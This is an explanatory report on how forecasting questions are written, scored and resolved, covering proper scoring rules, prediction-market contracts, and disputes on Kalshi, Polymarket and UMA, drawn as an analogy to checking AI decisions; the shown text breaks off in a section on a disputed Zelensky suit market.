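# Question Resolvability in Forecasting and the Checkability of AI Decisions

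## What it means for a forecasting question to resolve

A forecasting question is about a future event, and someone must be able to establish its answer later. The question resolves when that answer is officially determined. Until then, nobody can score the forecasts or pay out the bets on it. Question writers therefore attach resolution criteria, the written rules that specify which events, sources and dates make each answer correct. Every question also needs a resolver, the person, committee, vote or AI model that applies the criteria and declares the outcome.

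People forecast this way in tournaments, on standing platforms and in markets. In one large tournament, from 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to predict hundreds of events of the kind intelligence analysts face, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The groups could use any method, and the most accurate group won, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* reports that thousands of forecasters made over a million forecasts, mostly on questions that resolved within 12 months.

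A forecasting platform collects forecasts continuously. Metaculus, a leading platform, takes probabilities from anyone who signs up and publishes their median, giving more weight to recent forecasts. On a prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, participants instead buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on the event, and observers infer a probability from the price. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that US-registered exchanges added about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025. Trading on those exchanges exceeded 25 billion dollars in 2025, according to *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator. AI systems now compete too. *Programming Prescience* (2026), an interview study of 15 people who build forecasting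 bots, describes a quarterly tournament with a 50,000-dollar prize pool in which bots must forecast on their own, on questions written by human experts.

### The life of one question

One of Metaculus' examples is a typical forecasting question, "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?"

Any logged-in user can propose a question, though staff write many of them. Moderators pick the best proposals and edit them, aiming for wording whose meaning readers would agree on, both before and after the event. Forecasters sometimes test this by asking whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what the writer meant. Questions about unemployment are fairly easy to write because a government agency publishes the number every month. The writer also sets an open date, when forecasting starts; a close date, when it stops; and a resolution date, when the writer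 expects the answer to be available.

While the question is open, each forecaster enters a probability and can revise it at any time. Metaculus hides the median forecast at first so that the earliest entries do not anchor everyone else. Suppose one forecaster starts at 40% and moves to 20% as the unemployment rate falls.

The rate dropped below 5% before the period ended, and the question resolved No. Only administrators can resolve questions on Metaculus. They compare the published figure with the criteria and declare the outcome, and the platform then computes scores. This was a clean resolution, meaning one that happens on time and by the stated criteria, with no formal dispute and no annulment (cancelling the question so that no forecast on it counts).

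This question could resolve No in any month, but it could resolve Yes only at the very end. If the platform averaged scores only up to the resolution date, a forecaster could exploit this by entering something near 0% early on, while No was the only possible resolution, and moving up later. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the platform prevents this by averaging scores over the question's whole scheduled life and counting the days between an early resolution and the planned close as zeros.

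AI systems can now run most of this cycle. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write and filter 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and had other agents resolve them in January 2026. One was whether the National Hurricane Center's summary of the 2025 Atlantic season would list at least 15 named storms as of 23:59 UTC on 30 November. Its wording is fussier than the unemployment question's, but it also specifies a quantity, a threshold, a source and a deadline.

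### Scoring a probability

The IARPA tournament ranked its teams by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. On the unemployment question, which resolved No, a standing forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and one of 40% scores 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

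The Brier score takes its name from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page paper from the US Weather Bureau. Brier's version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, while the modern yes/no version runs from 0 to 1. Brier's main concern was that weather forecasters were gaming the scoring system. Working out which forecast would score well is often easier than predicting the weather, and a bad scoring scheme rewards forecasters who do that instead.

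A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is proper, as the table illustrates for someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and is deciding what probability to report. For comparison, the last column gives the unsquared gap between the forecast and the outcome.

| Report | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
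|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 90% instead worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25, because the larger penalty if the event doesn't happen outweighs the gain if it does. Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. Under absolute error, the same forecaster does best by claiming certainty, a failure that the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) sets as an exercise.

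*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives a one-line general proof for its benchmark of AI forecasters. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The q(1 − q) term is the uncertainty of the event itself (0.21 here). The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q.

Metaculus bases its scores on another proper rule, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This rule penalizes confident mistakes much more harshly. In Metaculus's worked example, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely expects to gain 28 points by reporting 80%, gain 21 by reporting 90%, and lose 34 by reporting 99%.

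A tournament can give forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities even if its scoring rule is proper. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York. If only first place matters, a forecaster in second place near the end has a reason to exaggerate and hope for luck. MacKay, who was leading the first tournament with a few games to go, submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. A proper score preserves the incentive to be honest only if rewards rise in proportion to it.

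### Contracts that pay a dollar or nothing

Prediction markets create a similar incentive without a scoring formula. A Yes contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a No contract does the opposite. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* describes how the exchange matches Yes and No buyers whose payments add up to one dollar, for example 60 cents for Yes and 40 cents for No.

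Someone who believes the chance is 70% and pays 60 cents for Yes expects to get 70 cents back on average, a gain of 10 cents. Someone who believes it is 50% can buy No at 40 cents and also expect to gain 10 cents. Buying Yes pushes its price up and buying No pushes it down, so each trader has a reason to move the price towards their own belief. Nobody has a reason to push it further, because a trader who pays 75 cents for a contract they think is worth 70 expects to lose 5. This ignores fees, limited funds and aversion to risk. People therefore usually read a 60-cent price as a 60% probability, a reading that the Congressional Research Service applies to liquid markets in particular.

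A trader's profit is an imperfect match for a proper score because it depends on timing, stake size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore prefer to rank AI forecasters by Brier score. The contract also pays according to what the resolver declares, so a trader who was right about the world but wrong about the declaration loses the stake. Because money is at stake, resolution matters more in markets than in a contest for points.

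### Forecasting and resolution are different jobs

Resolving a forecasting question means establishing what happened, whereas forecasting means estimating what will happen. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, argues that the two tasks make different demands on an AI system. A forecaster has to reason under uncertainty and is tested mainly on calibration, which means that events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. A resolver has to decide whether the evidence about a past event satisfies a set of criteria. Kota considers this closer to fact verification, where a system finds evidence for a claim and then judges the claim true or false.

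How hard a question is to forecast is a poor guide to how hard it is to resolve. No one can forecast a fair coin toss with better than 50% accuracy, but anyone who sees the coin land can resolve the question. Bosse and colleagues give an opposite example, which asks whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, under particular executive orders, between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Someone who follows sanctions policy might have a decent estimate, but the resolver has to go through the list itself, because a lack of news stories about new names does not show that there were none. The AI agents that relied on web searches got this question wrong.

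Even routine questions take some work to resolve. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of their questions carefully, with AI assistance. This took 13 minutes per question on average, and up to 55 minutes for the slowest. The time matters because a few questions are not enough to judge a forecaster.

### One outcome is a single draw

Suppose a forecaster says 70% and the event does not happen. The forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been exactly right, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Bosse and colleagues write that the correct answer to a forecasting question is a probability, and that the outcome is "only a single draw" from it. One outcome is therefore only weak evidence about whether a forecast was right, unlike a label in an ordinary classification test (cat or dog), which settles whether the answer was correct.

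Suppose two forecasters answer a series of unrelated questions, each with a true probability of 70%. The good forecaster always says 70% and the mediocre one always says 60%. When the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the good forecaster does better by 0.07. When it doesn't, their scores are 0.49 and 0.36, so the good forecaster does worse by 0.13. On average, the good forecaster leads by 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question.

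That lead is tiny next to the noise. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.092 per question, some nine times the lead. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a given lead. With the usual settings (a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of catching a real one) it becomes

n ≥ ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 520 questions.

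The number of questions needed rises steeply as the gap between the forecasters narrows. About 130 are enough if the mediocre forecaster says 50%, but it takes about 2,100 if that forecaster says 65%. Resolving 520 questions by hand at 13 minutes each would take around 113 hours.

These figures are rough and mostly optimistic. Real questions have varying, unknown probabilities, and many are correlated (one surprise election result can decide a dozen questions), so a tournament has fewer independent draws than questions. Still, simulations with more varied questions support the same conclusion. Bosse (2023), in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, drew true probabilities at random and compared a perfect forecaster with noisy ones. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 questions,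 which Bosse calls rather large for a typical tournament, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. The research company FutureSearch, in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, says that telling a good forecaster from a great one requires more than 1,000 hard questions.

One reader of Bosse's simulation objected that if 100 questions aren't enough to tell two forecasters apart, the difference may be too small to matter. Bosse replied that a consistent error of 10 points does matter. The market example supports this, because at a price of 65 cents the forecaster who believes 70% buys Yes and the one who believes 60% buys No. It would take hundreds of resolved questions to find out which one to follow.

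### Why compare this with AI decisions

People who are deciding what to hand over to AI systems have a related worry. They want to know how reliably, how cheaply and how soon someone could establish whether a system's decision was right. This report calls that checkability, and researchers have already proposed scales for rating how verifiable a task is. Forecasting has dealt with a similar question for years, because a platform cannot score forecasts on a question nobody can resolve, and a market that accepts such a question ends up with angry customers. Forecasting's rules and its record of failures come from questions about elections, storms and unemployment rates, so applying them to an AI system's decisions is an argument by analogy that has to be justified case by case.

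## Writing resolution criteria that two strangers would apply alike

The person who resolves a question is often not the person who wrote it, and neither knows most of the forecasters, so all they share is the text. Good criteria lead strangers to the same answer, even though they may want different outcomes. Writers can check a draft for this before anyone forecasts on it, and the best-known check is an imaginary conversation with a clairvoyant.

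### The clairvoyance test

A question passes the clairvoyance test if someone who can see the future could answer it without further explanation. The test comes from decision analysis, which builds mathematical models of difficult choices. Ronald Howard, one of the field's founders, wanted to know whether the quantities in such a model were defined well enough for the decision at hand. His 1988 definition gave the clairvoyant access to all future newspapers and all readings of physical devices. In later teaching, he added that the clairvoyant knows every event and every measurable quantity but has no judgment. This restriction matters most, because a clairvoyant without judgment can report how many ships sank in a strait but not whether the fighting amounted to a war.

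Forecasters mostly know the test through Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose Good Judgment Project won the IARPA tournament. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* name it after him. One question they say fails the test is "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?", because countries now rarely declare war and prefer terms like "special military operations". Another is whether the US will decline as a world power. Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050, and whether its publicly held debt will rise above 200% of GDP. The debt question still needs a deadline, because without one it could never resolve No.

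A question can pass the clairvoyant test and still be useless. A clairvoyant could say whether the number of fish in the North Sea will be even at noon on January 1, 2030, but no human resolver could find out. Forecasters can also misread a clear question. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls one about whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters read this as "Did Israel kill Arafat?", found the suggestion offensive, and answered No to that question instead. The best forecasters considered the other ways polonium could have got there and gave a higher probability. The investigators did find evidence of polonium.

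### The parts of a criterion

Every criterion starts with an event, and the writer has to define each term the answer depends on and decide the borderline cases in advance. Metaculus tells writers not to worry about being pedantic. Its *Question Approval Checklist*, which moderators use to vet submissions, warns against events that consist of somebody saying particular words. For example, "When will the losing candidate concede?" is hard to resolve because politicians under pressure tend to say something vague, and forecasters then argue over whether it was a concession.

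If the event involves a quantity, the criterion needs a threshold and a unit. "Dollars" can mean dollars of the day or dollars adjusted for inflation. At 3% inflation, a 100-dollar threshold loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, so Metaculus generally prefers inflation-adjusted amounts for questions that run that long.

Dates should be absolute and include a time zone. Someone who finds the question a decade later will have a hard time interpreting a phrase like "in the next 100 years", and January 1 begins in Tokyo 14 hours before it begins in New York.

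Naming a source can change what a question is about. Someone who asks when the World Health Organization will declare a pandemic over wants to know what the organization will do. Someone who asks whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA probably wants to know about the temperature, and names NASA only as a convenient source. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer unless its author stresses otherwise. For questions about the true answer, it also asks for fallback sources in case the main one stops publishing, which becomes a serious problem for questions that run for decades.

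Finally, the criterion has to specify who decides the outcome. Metaculus accepts its own administrators or an outside publication but rejects methods such as polling commenters. It also turns down most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The average question that Bosse and colleagues' expert resolved by hand would fall just within that limit, while the slowest would need an exception.

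Many people read only a question's headline, so moderators check that it makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the detailed criteria.

### How criteria fail

A term can remain ambiguous even after the writer of the criteria tries to define it. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, Kalshi and Polymarket both ran markets on who would perform at the halftime show. The rapper Cardi B appeared on stage, danced and mouthed lyrics, but had no microphone and did not audibly sing, according to the law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*. Polymarket decided that this was a performance and paid Yes. Kalshi's rules, as described in DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, counted singing and dancing but not "just dancing in the background." They did not make clear whether to count someone who danced in the foreground and may or may not have been singing. Kalshi,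 whose halftime market had drawn more than 47 million dollars in trades, settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No.

Other criteria fail because they don't specify what to do in a case that then occurs. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris, two members of the effective altruism community, bet on whether by the end of 2021 a restaurant would be "regularly" selling an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under 100 dollars. In December 2020 a private members' club in Singapore began selling chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured meat, at roughly 17 US dollars for two dishes. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* reports that the club had stopped by October 2021, citing production delays. The nuggets met the price and ingredient conditions, but it was unclear whether a members' club was a restaurant, whether under a year of sales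 was "regular", and whether "by the end of 2021" meant at any time before then or still going on at that point. A company test kitchen also served cultured meat, but it gave the food away, which arguably was not selling it. The bettors had to bring in an arbiter, who remained unsure of the decision even after making it. By contrast, Metaculus' *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017) resolved Yes on December 19, 2020, the day of the first sale in Singapore, apparently because one sale was enough without the word "regularly" in the headline.

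Clear criteria can still yield an answer that looks wrong. In 2006 the betting exchange Tradesports ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace. North Korea launched missiles, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to comment on the details for security reasons, so traders who had correctly predicted the launch lost.

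Kalshi's market on US student debt, which ran until January 2023, had the headline "Will student debt be forgiven?" Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2022) defined the terms carefully. Forgiveness had to be "broad-based", with a maximum benefit of at least 5,000 dollars, and had to come through an act of Congress or an executive order. The terms also listed twelve permissible restrictions on who could benefit, ten examples of actions that would count, and eight that would not.

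On August 24, 2022, President Biden announced a forgiveness plan that used neither of the methods that counted. Kalshi then emailed traders that forgiveness through a presidential memo or a Department of Education rule would not count, and that in that case the market would stay open until January 2023 and resolve No. People who had bought Yes because of the headline felt they had lost on a technicality.

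They had a point, but the headline didn't clearly favor them either. Biden later said that the plan had passed and was in effect, but Jacobson's fact-check, *Joe Biden's false claims about student loan forgiveness*, found that Congress had never passed it and that a court was blocking it. A blocked plan arguably doesn't count as forgiveness. Yet Kalshi's terms counted orders and laws that took effect after the deadline, so the same plan, signed as an executive order, would probably have resolved the market to Yes before borrowers got any relief. The outcome depended on the type of document, which hardly any trader had set out to forecast. David Epstein's similar question on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, at least made clear in advance that neither an injunction nor a late effective date would affect its resolution.

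Writers also overlook trivial ways for a question to resolve Yes. Suppose a question meant to measure tension between rival navies asks whether an incident in the South China Sea will kill anyone. It would resolve Yes if a warship accidentally ran over a fishing boat and killed someone aboard. A question about when an AI will outplay humans at the video game Angry Birds may depend mainly on whether any competent lab decides to try. On markets, traders can sometimes bring about the result themselves. Polymarket once took bets on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. It subtracted the account's total at the start from the total at the end, so deleting tweets lowered the count. Someone went to the rapper's live stream, tipped a couple of hundred dollars and offered more for deleting tweets. He deleted a lot of them, and several traders made over 10,000 dollars each.

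A badly chosen threshold is a problem that is harder to notice, because the question resolves without dispute but nobody learns anything. Every forecaster would easily give the same answer if asked whether global investment in AI research would stay below 100 trillion dollars in 2021, since that is about the size of the world economy. If a question asks when machines will be able to do 100% of jobs, rather than 99.999%, the answer depends entirely on a handful of unusual occupations. Thresholds are most useful near the values that informed people disagree about.

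### Making one vague question precise

An invented example shows what the writer gives up in revising a question. Someone at a pharmaceutical company asks, "Will the new drug be a success?" The clairvoyant asks whether that means success for patients, the regulator or shareholders. The writer, who cares about heart attacks, revises the question three times.

| Revised question | Gain in precision | Loss of meaning |
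|---|---|---|
| Will drug X prevent heart attacks? | Everyone is now talking about the same benefit. | Side effects, price and sales no longer matter. |
| Will drug X's main trial show, by the end of 2028, that it prevents more heart attacks than a placebo? | There is a comparison, an event and a deadline. | Trial volunteers replace ordinary patients, and a good drug with a slow trial counts as a failure. |
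| Will the first published results of that trial, appearing before 00:00 UTC on January 1, 2029, give a hazard ratio below 0.80 for heart attacks? | Two strangers with the published results would give the same answer. | A ratio of 0.81 counts the same as no effect at all. |

A hazard ratio of 0.80 means that patients on the drug have heart attacks at 80% of the rate of patients on the placebo. The last version also needs a few more rules. The question resolves based on a journal article or, if none is published by the deadline, on the results posted in the official US trial registry. If neither exists by then, it resolves No. Results from a trial that stopped early still count. The platform's administrators decide how the question resolves.

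That question would probably resolve without a dispute. But it would resolve Yes for a drug that reaches 0.79 and causes many fatal bleeds, and a delay at a journal could turn a Yes into a No if the company were also slow to post its results. The person who asked wanted to know whether the drug was worth having. They can't learn that from either the original wording or the final one, though they can at least learn something from the final one.

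### Letter and intent

However carefully the writer drafts the criteria, some event will eventually fall outside them or make them produce a silly answer. The resolver then has to choose between applying the text as written and resolving the question according to its purpose.

People who favor following the letter of a question point out that forecasters base their predictions on the text. If resolvers can depart from it, forecasters have to predict the resolver's sympathies as well as the event, and market prices come to reflect opinions about the resolver. A small group of friends can accept this because they know how each other thinks, but thousands of strangers with money at stake can't. Fixed rules also protect against a resolver who favors one outcome or is under pressure from a large customer. Similarly, a camera can enforce a speed limit of 50, but a ban on "unsafe" driving relies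 on the officer's discretion.

The argument for resolving questions by their intent is that people ask them to learn about the world. Suppose a platform asks whether Congress will pass a particular gun bill, and Congress copies the bill's contents into a larger law and passes that. Read literally, the question resolves No, which misinforms anyone who wanted to know whether Congress would pass those gun measures. Adding more rules doesn't reliably help, because each one creates another way for the fine print to conflict with the headline, as the student debt traders discovered. Accounting has the same problem. When the rules are detailed, people find gaps in them and regulators have to keep patching them, while a system based on principles can require an honest picture of the company.

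One compromise is to let intent settle ambiguous wording but never override clear wording. This seems right, but people disagree about which wording is clear, and they disagree most when they have money on the answer, as in the Polymarket dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit.

Exchanges that present themselves as strict rule-followers also keep some discretion. The student debt terms allowed Kalshi to name a new source and change the contract's specifications after trading had begun if something undermined the original source. Kalshi used its judgment more visibly in a 2026 market on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. US-regorated exchanges may not offer markets that settle directly on a death, so under an exception in this one, the contracts would settle at an earlier traded price if he died. One disclaimer set that price at the last trade before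 "confirmed reporting of death". InGame reports that the price jumped during the US and Israeli strikes on Iran, when rumors of Khamenei's death were spreading but unconfirmed. Following the disclaimer would have amounted to paying out on the death, which the exception existed to prevent. Kalshi called the wording "grammatically ambiguous" and used the last price before the strikes. According to DL News, its chief executive maintained that the rules had never changed but conceded that their presentation should change. He promised to refund all fees and reimburse traders who had bought after the death.

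Writing the purpose into the question would have helped there. It would have helped less with the student debt question, whose stated purpose was to ask whether broad-based forgiveness would happen. A resolver who knew that purpose would still have had to decide whether a plan stuck in court counted as forgiveness.

### Rigor and relevance

The drug example illustrates what Tetlock calls the trade-off between rigor and relevance. Rigorous questions resolve within a set time and leave no room for argument about the answer. Relevant questions address policymakers' worries, such as whether the Eurozone is stable or what Vladimir Putin intends, but tournaments can't use them as they stand. Critics compare tournament organizers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that's where he can see. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* lists cost and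 the weak link between rigorous questions and actual decisions as two obstacles to practical use.

Tetlock replies by asking many small questions that bear on one large one. He calls such a set a question cluster. Nobody can resolve "Will China become more aggressive?", but a tournament can include questions about a clash with Japan around disputed islands, interference with US naval forces in the Western Pacific, Chinese defense spending and drone sales. Each answer should shift an observer's view of the large question a little, by an amount that depends on how much more likely the event is under one view than under the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a naval clash within the year has a 30% chance if China is becoming more aggressive and a 10% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75% after a clash, and to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 44% after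 a year without one.

Several indicators together can shift the estimate much further, provided they don't all measure the same thing. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) therefore look for indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with each other. They admit that the simplest clusters of indicators are based on informed observers' hunches.

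At Tetlock's 2015 class, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that a cluster of small questions may not answer the big one. China might do any of the listed things for a passing local reason, and a country that did several of them might still hold back from anything big. Tetlock agreed that the cluster "doesn't necessarily mean anything of the sort" but defended it as a way to tip a debate in one direction. It can do that only if the people in the debate accept the likelihoods. Ideally, Tetlock would have opposing commentators nominate the questions and say beforehand which answers would change their minds.

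Conditional trees make the links between events explicit. A tree starts with an early event, splits into a branch where it happens and one where it doesn't, and asks for the probability of the next event on each branch, until it reaches the outcome that matters. An early question is useful if the probability of that outcome differs between its branches. In Karger and colleagues' illustration, AI becoming strong at software engineering by 2030 raises the probability of explosive economic growth by 2045 from 10% to 45%. A tree that starts with the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series gives 15% on both branches, so its first question doesn't help predict growth. They propose scoring a split by the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches, divided by how much forecasters disagree within each branch.

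In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried the method for the Forecasting Research Institute on the question of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting track records. In sessions of about an hour, each interviewee named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate. The researchers turned these into 75 resolvable questions.

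Eight superforecasters then rated the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate of the large question. It takes account of how likely the event is. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 2%. An event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that to 11%, and its absence would lower it to 1%, so the estimate moves by 1.8 percentage points on average. A far more dramatic event that would raise the risk to 50%, but has only a 0.1% chance of happening, moves it by about 0.1 points on average. (These numbers are invented, and average movement is just one simple way to measure the idea.)

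The comparison group was the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two existing platforms, subject to some other criteria. Nine of the 13 tree questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant. The best tree question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, would reduce uncertainty about extinction by an expected 6.3%, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

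The ninefold figure needs some discounting. Platforms don't try to pick questions that are informative about extinction, and their users often choose topics that interest them, so their questions were easy to beat. There were only eight raters, and some of the forecasts took a minute or less. Most importantly, the ratings record how much people think they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030, as the questions begin to resolve, whether forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted.

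The tree questions also reintroduce some of the difficulty they were meant to avoid. One of the most informative resolves Yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing assets in a way that affects at least 1% of the population for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The percentages are exact, but a resolver also needs a rule for deciding whether the AI system froze the accounts or officials did so with its help. Working out such definitions for 75 questions took a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and think language models could do some of the drafting.

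## Settling ambiguous and disputed outcomes

When the written criteria don't settle a case, the outcome depends on who has the authority to decide it. Metaculus and Kalshi decide these cases themselves. Polymarket's main platform sends contested cases to outsiders, who vote with cryptocurrency tokens.

### Who decides

Metaculus's administrators follow a reasonable reading of the written criteria whenever they can. They can replace a source that has shut down, clarify a question that is still open, and correct a resolution that turns out to be wrong. Complaints about unclear wording must meet a higher standard of evidence if nobody raised them before the question closed, which discourages forecasters from saving an objection until they know they have lost. For questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus uses a Resolution Council, one or more people named in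 the criteria who decide the outcome. A council makes an answer more likely, but forecasters are then partly predicting what its members will think.

Kalshi's staff decide how its markets settle, and an internal Outcome Review Committee handles contested cases. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, reports that the company has the final say on every market. A Kalshi spokesperson told Devor that it avoids disputes by writing contracts that provide for every possible scenario, but its contracts for the Super Bowl and Khamenei markets did not clearly cover what happened. In-house resolution is fast, and traders know who is responsible, but Kalshi judges complaints about contracts it wrote and has a commercial interest in which customers it upsets.

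In 2022, Polymarket began outsourcing disputes to UMA, a protocol whose token holders vote on what happened. Chepkova (2026) writes in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that this strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralized offshore system beyond the CFTC's reach. Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve. Its newer US platform does not use UMA, but most Polymarket trading takes place on the international platform.

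### How UMA settles a market

UMA runs an "optimistic oracle", a service that supplies facts about the outside world to software that pays out automatically. It is called optimistic because it accepts any answer that nobody challenges. The steps below come mainly from *Resolution*, Polymarket's current guide for traders.

1. A proposer names an outcome and posts a bond, typically 750 dollars.
2. Anyone has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market resolves, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
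3. A dispute leads to a second proposal, which stands if nobody disputes it.
4. A second dispute sends the question to UMA's token holders. They debate it for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat platform, and then vote for about 48 hours, with one vote per token.
5. Whoever was right about the disputed proposal gets their bond back plus half of the other side's.
6. Voters who chose the losing answer forfeit part of the tokens they staked, and voters who chose the winning answer receive them.

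An undisputed market resolves about two hours after the proposal. One that goes to a vote takes four to six days, and trading continues in the meantime.

The bonds are too small to deter frivolous disputes in a market where people have bet millions. They deter only people who have no bets. Winning a dispute earns 375 dollars and losing one costs 750, so for a neutral observer, forcing a vote pays on average only if the chance of winning is above 750 / (750 + 375) ≈ 67%. A trader who holds 10,000 Yes contracts when someone proposes No would gain 10,375 dollars by overturning the proposal, so a dispute pays on average if the chance of winning is above 750 / (750 + 10,375) ≈ 7%.

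Inexperienced users also often proposed outcomes too early, losing their bonds and delaying markets by up to four days. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a new version of the system that accepts proposals only from approved addresses but still lets anyone dispute them. At the time, it was unclear when Polymarket would fully adopt this version, and Polymarket's guide still says that anyone can propose.

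### Voting with the majority

UMA can't check votes against the truth, because the vote is supposed to establish it. UMA treats any vote for the losing side as "incorrect", so each voter avoids the penalty by choosing the answer they expect most others to choose. When the facts are plain, that is probably the true answer, since everyone expects everyone else to see it. When the facts are unclear, voters look for other clues about how the majority will vote.

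This happened in a market on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that they had spoken about the war in Iran, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. On March 29 the price of Yes rose as high as 96.5 cents without any new news, apparently because a voter with roughly 10% of the votes had announced a Yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken that month. Dozens of voters switched sides and the market resolved No. Polymarket's rules describe such statements as "additional context" for voters to consider, but according to Devor, this one effectively settled the question.

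The penalty for voting with the minority also has to exceed what a voter can expect to gain by swaying the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1% of the voter's stake. Someone who has staked 100,000 dollars' worth of tokens risks 1,000 dollars. If that person also holds contracts that would pay 50,000 dollars on a Yes, voting Yes against the expected majority is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a Yes by more than 2 percentage points. Only a large voter might have that much influence.

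In principle, someone could also buy enough UMA tokens to decide the vote. All the tokens together were worth about 46 million dollars in May 2026, and some markets have several times that in trading volume. Volume overstates the money at stake, though, because the same contracts change hands many times. An attacker would also drive up the price of the tokens while buying them, and would probably ruin their value by using them to decide the vote.

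Even so, in March 2025 one of the largest token holders helped push through the wrong answer that Ukraine and the United States had already agreed to a minerals deal. Polymarket promised better monitoring, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, but gave no refunds, saying this was not a market failure.

Polymarket had been more generous in 2024, in a market on whether "a preponderance of evidence" suggested that Trump's son Barron had been involved in creating a cryptocurrency called DJT. DL News reported that UMA's voters said No, based on the evidence available by June 23. Polymarket announced that the voters were wrong and refunded traders. UMA's vote is therefore final only when Polymarket chooses not to intervene, and traders can't tell in advance whether it will.

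### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit in public between May 22 and June 30. Zelensky had mostly worn military-style clothes since Russia's full-scale invasion. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked traditional elements such as a matching set or a tie (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*).

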